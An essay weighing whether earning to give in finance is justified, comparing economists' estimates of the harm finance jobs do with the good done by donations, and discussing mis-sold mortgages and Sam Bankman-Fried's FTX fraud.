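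Some firms sell people products that will hurt them, as many mortgage lenders did before the 2008 crisis. Others speculate in food. The contributor to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog thought that speculation causes hunger by making food prices swing, and MacAskill's example of the wheat speculator rests on the same belief. A commenter replied that economists since Adam Smith have argued the opposite. A dealer who buys grain when it is plentiful and sells it when it is scarce lowers the price when people most need it. But a trader who buys because prices are rising and sells because they are falling can make the swings worse. The harm therefore depends on the kind of trade, and neither the contributor nor the commenter offered figures.

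The last complaint is that finance takes talented people away from more useful work. According to The Penn Gazette, nearly half of the University of Pennsylvania's graduates who went straight into full-time jobs in recent years chose finance or consulting. Unlike the other complaints, this one concerns a failure to help, since a person who decides not to become a medical researcher does not injure patients by doing so. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to help should give this complaint less weight than a deceptive loan, while a consequentialist would count both in full.

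### What economists have estimated

Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, asked whether income tax could draw able people into more useful professions. They therefore needed to know how much each profession adds to other people's incomes or takes from them. For finance they used a study by Kenneth French, who subtracted what investors would have paid in index-fund fees from what they actually paid. In Lockwood and colleagues' 2015 draft, the difference for 2005 is $90.7 billion, or 1.4 per cent of the $6.3 trillion that Americans earned; a later version puts it at 1.5 per cent. They treated the whole amount as waste, because other economists had found that share and bond prices predicted companies' earnings no better than in 1960, although finance had grown enormously.

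80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* converted this into a figure for each job. People in finance earned 4.6 per cent of all income, so a loss of 1.5 per cent comes to about 33 cents for every dollar they earned. Their mean income was about $319,000, which gives:

(1.5 / 4.6) × $319,000 = $104,000

The same method gives these figures for other professions:

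| Profession | Effect on others per job, per year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research | +$950,000 | What people would pay for the longer lives that medical research brings |
| Teaching | +$131,000 | Higher earnings from an extra year of school, minus teachers' pay |
| Engineering and programming | +$19,000 | Comparison of growth across countries |
| Consulting and operations | $0 | An experiment with consultants in Indian factories |
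| Law | −$31,000 | Comparison of growth across countries |
| Management | −$65,000 | Studies that disagree about whether chief executives earn their pay |
| Finance | −$104,000 | Fees of active funds minus fees of index funds |

These numbers look far more exact than they are. The figure for research is the average of three estimates that range from $294,000 to $2 million. The figure for law rests on a finding that economies grew slightly more slowly in countries where more students studied law, a difference that could have many other causes. Lockwood and colleagues called their inputs "highly uncertain extrapolations from heterogeneous and not easily comparable studies". Where they found no estimate, as for doctors who do no research, they entered zero. 80,000 Hours suspected that most of the true effects are closer to zero than the table suggests.

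The $104,000 figure for finance is based on fees that investors pay for funds they choose, whereas an externality normally falls on people who did not agree to the transaction. The figure covers only the complaint about worthless services and leaves out crises, deceptive loans and hungry families. It is also an average across very unequal incomes. In the 2015 draft, the median worker in finance earned $85,000 and one in a hundred earned more than $2 million. At a loss of 33 cents per dollar earned, the median worker would account for about $28,000.

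A newer estimate is more favourable to high earners in general. Kleven (2025), in *Externalities and the Taxation of Top Earners*, used a Swedish study of the effects of wealthy people emigrating because of a wealth tax. A one-percentage-point rise in the tax reduced their number by 1.76 per cent and the country's output by 0.13 per cent. Allowing for income that the emigrants continued to earn in Sweden, Kleven calculated that when top earners' incomes rise by 10 per cent, everyone else's rise by about 1.1 per cent. He warned that this estimate rests on a single study. It is also of little use for judging finance, because most of the lost output came from businesses that closed when their owners left, and a trader who moves abroad does not usually cause a business to close.

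### Seven pounds destroyed for each pound created

The British think tank New Economics Foundation gave a much harsher estimate in *A bit rich* (2009), claiming that leading bankers in the City of London destroy £7 of value for every £1 they create, whereas childcare workers create at least £7 for every £1 they are paid.

To reach the figure for bankers, the New Economics Foundation estimated what the financial crisis cost Britain. It compared the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of British output from April 2008 and October 2009, then added a lasting loss of productive capacity and the extra government debt, for a total of £2.7 trillion. The foundation blamed all of it on a few thousand financiers who received bonuses of over £1 million, which made each responsible for £668 million, or £33.4 million a year over a 20-year career. It credited each with £4.71 million a year for output,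 taxes and jobs.

Most of the result comes from blaming these few thousand people for the whole crisis. American mortgage lenders, credit-rating agencies, regulators and bank directors also contributed to it. On the foundation's own figures, the financiers did net harm only if they caused more than 14 per cent of the loss. That is possible, but the foundation did not try to show it. It also counted part of the loss twice, because lower output reduced tax revenue, which was part of the reason governments borrowed more. But it left out the harm to the rest of the world.

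The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Lockwood and colleagues estimated an average for a whole profession, counting fees but not the crisis. The foundation's figure covers only the profession's most powerful members and includes the crisis but not fees. Neither estimate measures the difference made by one more recruit.

### A donor who earns $200,000

80,000 Hours applied its own test to a worker who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 of it to charities that GiveWell recommends. It measured everything against the good done by giving one dollar to a random American. It assumed that a dollar does 20 times as much good through GiveDirectly, which hands out cash to people about 100 times poorer, and four times as much again through the Against Malaria Foundation. The donation is therefore worth:

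$50,000 × 20 × 4 = $4 million

80,000 Hours estimates the harm at about 30 per cent of salary, or roughly $70,000, so the benefit is about 57 times the harm. This is below the ratio of 100 to 1 that the organisation suggests for breaking serious moral rules, but just above the 50.5 to 1 that someone would require if they gave equal credence to that ratio and to consequentialism.

80,000 Hours assumed that a $50,000 donation would save about seven lives, but at GiveWell's current figure of $5,500 per life it would save about nine. If each life is worth as much as in the original example, the donation is now worth $5.2 million and the ratio rises to 74.

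The value placed on a life matters more than this change in price. Equating seven lives with $4 million values each at about $571,000, or less than $10,000 per healthy year for a child who gains 60. Suppose instead that losing $100,000 is as bad for an American as losing one healthy year. The worker's $70,000 of harm then equals 0.7 healthy years, the donation gains 545, and the ratio of benefit to harm is nearly 800. Someone who thinks the financial losses will drive people to illness or suicide would choose a less favourable rate.

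One more worker could do less or more harm than the average. If bankers take the best opportunities first, a new recruit gets the less profitable ones and probably does less damage. But 80,000 Hours also considered that a small financial sector might be useful and that the harm might come from firms competing desperately for the last few profits, in which case the newest recruits would do the most harm. The table shows how much such assumptions matter, using the original example's value for a life saved.

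| Assumptions | Harm | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' original example | $70,000 | $4 million | 57 |
| At $5,500 per life saved | $70,000 | $5.2 million | 74 |
| The same, if she adds only half a job to the industry | $35,000 | $5.2 million | 148 |
| The same as the second row, if her work also makes a crisis more likely | $112,000 | $5.2 million | 46 |
| The same as the second row, if she could give $30,000 from a harmless job | $70,000 | $2.1 million | 30 |
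| She sells 100 loans a year that cost each borrower $50,000 | $5 million | $5.2 million | 1 |

The crisis row adds 80,000 Hours' rough estimate of $42,000 for jobs that make a crisis more likely. The row about a harmless job is the most relevant to many applicants. 80,000 Hours thought that founding a technology company offers similar expected earnings at higher risk and often does more direct good.

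Donations could also offset the loss of talent. By the figures above, an average researcher who moves to finance deprives other people of $950,000 of benefit a year and costs them another $104,000. At the updated value of a donation, she could make up for both by giving about $10,000 a year, though an unusually gifted scientist would have to give far more. The same rate also weakens the New Economics Foundation's charge. Even a banker who destroyed as much as it claimed could match the net loss by giving about £276,000 a year, which is affordable on a salary of several million pounds, but this would fall far short of justifying the loss.

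### The bankers hidden in an average

In 2013, before it had any of these estimates, 80,000 Hours tried to show that a Goldman Sachs employee who donated half their pay could hardly do net harm. The bank's average employee earned $500,000, and half of that, given to the Against Malaria Foundation, would save about 100 lives a year at the prices of the time. If the average employee did enough harm to cancel this benefit, the bank's 32,000 employees would together do as much harm as 3.2 million deaths a year, over 5 per cent of all deaths worldwide. If the rest of American finance were equally harmful, it would do more harm each year than all the deaths in the world.

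At $5,500 per life, the same donation saves only 45 people, and the number of deaths bankers would have to cause to offset such donations falls to about 1.5 million. It is still hard to believe that they cause that many. The argument works well against the view that typical bankers do more harm than such donations could do good.

But it does not clear any particular banker. Suppose 1,000 of the 32,000 employees each cause harm equivalent to 50 deaths a year and the others cause none. The total harm is equivalent to 50,000 deaths, an average of less than two per employee, so the bank passes the test easily. Yet each of the 1,000 does more harm than a $250,000 donation could offset. 80,000 Hours later accepted that some executives who oversaw bad lending before the crisis probably did more harm than their donations could have made up for.

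The Oxford blog's contributor pressed this point by quoting Brooke Allen, who had worked on Wall Street for over thirty years. Allen asked how much everyone in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans and selling them to investors, would have to give to charity to undo the harm, and answered, "More than they have ever made."

Taken literally, this is a strong claim, because a donated dollar can do about 100 times as much good as a dollar lost by a typical American. If the people in that business had earned $100 billion in total, the claim would hold only if they had caused others to lose more than $10 trillion. A worldwide crisis can cost that much (the New Economics Foundation put Britain's share alone at £2.7 trillion), but the industry did not cause all of it. Allen may have been wrong about the total but right that some of his colleagues could never have repaid what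 they cost other people.

### A trader, a fund manager and a loan seller

The moral tests also distinguish between jobs that an average lumps together. A hedge-fund trader, for example, makes money by buying from people who sell too cheaply and selling to people who pay too much. Her profit is their loss, so she needs them to lose, whereas the wheat speculator does not need anyone to go hungry. On Quinn's version of double effect, this counts against her. But the other investors are also trying to make money at somebody else's expense, and they know that some trades lose money. 80,000 Hours compares this to winning at poker, and adds that the richest 1 per cent own most of the wealth in financial markets.

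Consent is therefore the trader's best defence. It also shows that asking whether a worker harms people as a means is not enough, since a poker player does that too, but to opponents who agreed to play. The defence has limits, however, because some of the money on the other side of her trades belongs to teachers and nurses who may not know that their pension funds are trading for them. If the trader's fund borrows so much that its collapse could bring down a bank, she also puts at risk people who took no part in the trading.

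An overpaid fund manager does not need her clients to lose money. She wants to beat the market for them, but on average managers like her do not. 80,000 Hours thought the work was wasteful but permissible as long as she doesn't deceive anyone, and better if she gives away her fees. A benefit-to-harm ratio of two to five would then be enough, and hers is far higher.

She may be deceiving people even though the documents state her fee, because many savers do not realise that a charge of 1 per cent could take more than a fifth of their final savings. She could ask herself whether her clients would stay if she explained this plainly. If most would, they have consented, but if her income depends on their never finding out, she is closer to Omar, the poker player whose money comes mainly from opponents who cannot stop.

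Before 2008, some lenders sold mortgages to people they knew probably could not keep up the payments if interest rates rose slightly. They did not make this risk clear, and some applications stated false incomes. According to 80,000 Hours, leading banks have since paid over $100 billion in fines for such activities. A seller who worked this way fails every test. She needed the borrower to sign something he would have refused if he had understood it. He could not consent to a risk she had hidden, she knew far more than he did, and she took a commission while he stood to lose his home. She was often also breaking the law.

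Her donations count in defense of a harmful act only to the extent that the act made them possible. Suppose she is honest with everyone except one family a year, whom she misleads into a loan that costs them $50,000. If she gives away $50,000 of her salary, the donation does $5.2 million worth of good, which is 104 times the harm and appears to pass 80,000 Hours' test of 100 to 1. But she could have given nearly all of that money without the lie. If the bad loan earned her a commission of $2,000, only that money depends on deceiving the family. Donating it does about $208,000 worth of good, or about four times the harm. People who defend a harmful act by pointing to the good done by a whole career usually make the mistake of counting good that didn't depend on the act.

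A more scrupulous seller could instead refuse to make the worst loans, though 80,000 Hours admitted that pressure to earn more could make it hard for her to keep her job. She could also expose what she found. In 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president of the energy company Enron, sent its chief executive a seven-page message about false accounts. The company confiscated her hard drive and moved her desk, and went bankrupt four months later. Watkins was courageous, but few loan sellers would have known enough to bring down a bank.

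### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried first earned to give in an ordinary way. He learned of the idea from MacAskill as a student and went to work at the trading firm Jane Street, where he gave away about half his pay. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX two years later.

FTX told customers that the money they deposited remained theirs. At Sam Bankman-Fried's trial in New York in October 2023, prosecutors showed that Alameda had secretly taken billions of dollars of these deposits. FTX's software exempted Alameda from the rules that stopped other traders from running up debts they could not cover. Alameda used the money to repay its lenders and make risky investments, and some of it went on property in the Bahamas and political donations. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she had drawn up several versions of its balance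 sheet to hide the problem from a lender, and that Bankman-Fried had chosen which one to send. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing.

The jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for FTX's investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders. Bankman-Fried appealed, and the federal appeals court in New York heard the case in November 2025. His lawyers argued that the jury should have heard evidence that FTX had enough assets to repay its customers. FTX's bankruptcy managers later recovered enough to promise most customers more than their accounts had been worth on the day FTX failed. But cryptocurrency prices had risen steeply by then, and the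 customers had gone without their money for years. Kaplan said that a thief who gambles with stolen money and wins should not get a shorter sentence for it.

The evidence about his motives is mixed. Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying or stealing fitted into that view. She also said he would toss a coin that might destroy the world if the other result made the world more than twice as good. She was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but the remark about the coin resembles things he had said in public. But in messages to a journalist shortly after the collapse, he agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He may have reasoned from net good, used such reasoning as an excuse, or done both at different times.

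The coin toss shows how such reasoning can go wrong even if only consequences matter. Suppose a donor repeatedly stakes his whole fortune on a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling it and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything. Each bet raises the expected total by 2 per cent, but after ten bets he has only one chance in 840 of having any money left. A consequentialist has a good reason to refuse even the first bet, because doubling the money does not double the good. If the first billion dollars would save 200,000 lives and the second, spent on less urgent needs, would save 150,000, the bet would save 178,500 lives on average, compared with 200,000 from keeping the first billion. Bankman-Fried was also betting with customers' deposits without their consent.

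Critics of consequentialism see Bankman-Fried's crimes as a natural result of the theory, since a person who believes that only the total good matters can always imagine enough good to excuse a theft. When FTX collapsed, MacAskill replied that he and others had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had not listened. 80,000 Hours now cites the charges against Bankman-Fried when it rules out such fraud.

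The fraud did enormous harm, so consequentialists can condemn it as firmly as anyone, and it cannot show that their theory is false. But even a true theory can be dangerous when applied by someone who weighs the harms and benefits of his own work, stands to become very rich, and is sure he will win the next bet. Bankman-Fried also had a harmless alternative that people in such positions often overlook. He could have stayed at Jane Street and given away $500,000 a year, saving about 90 lives a year without using anyone's deposits.
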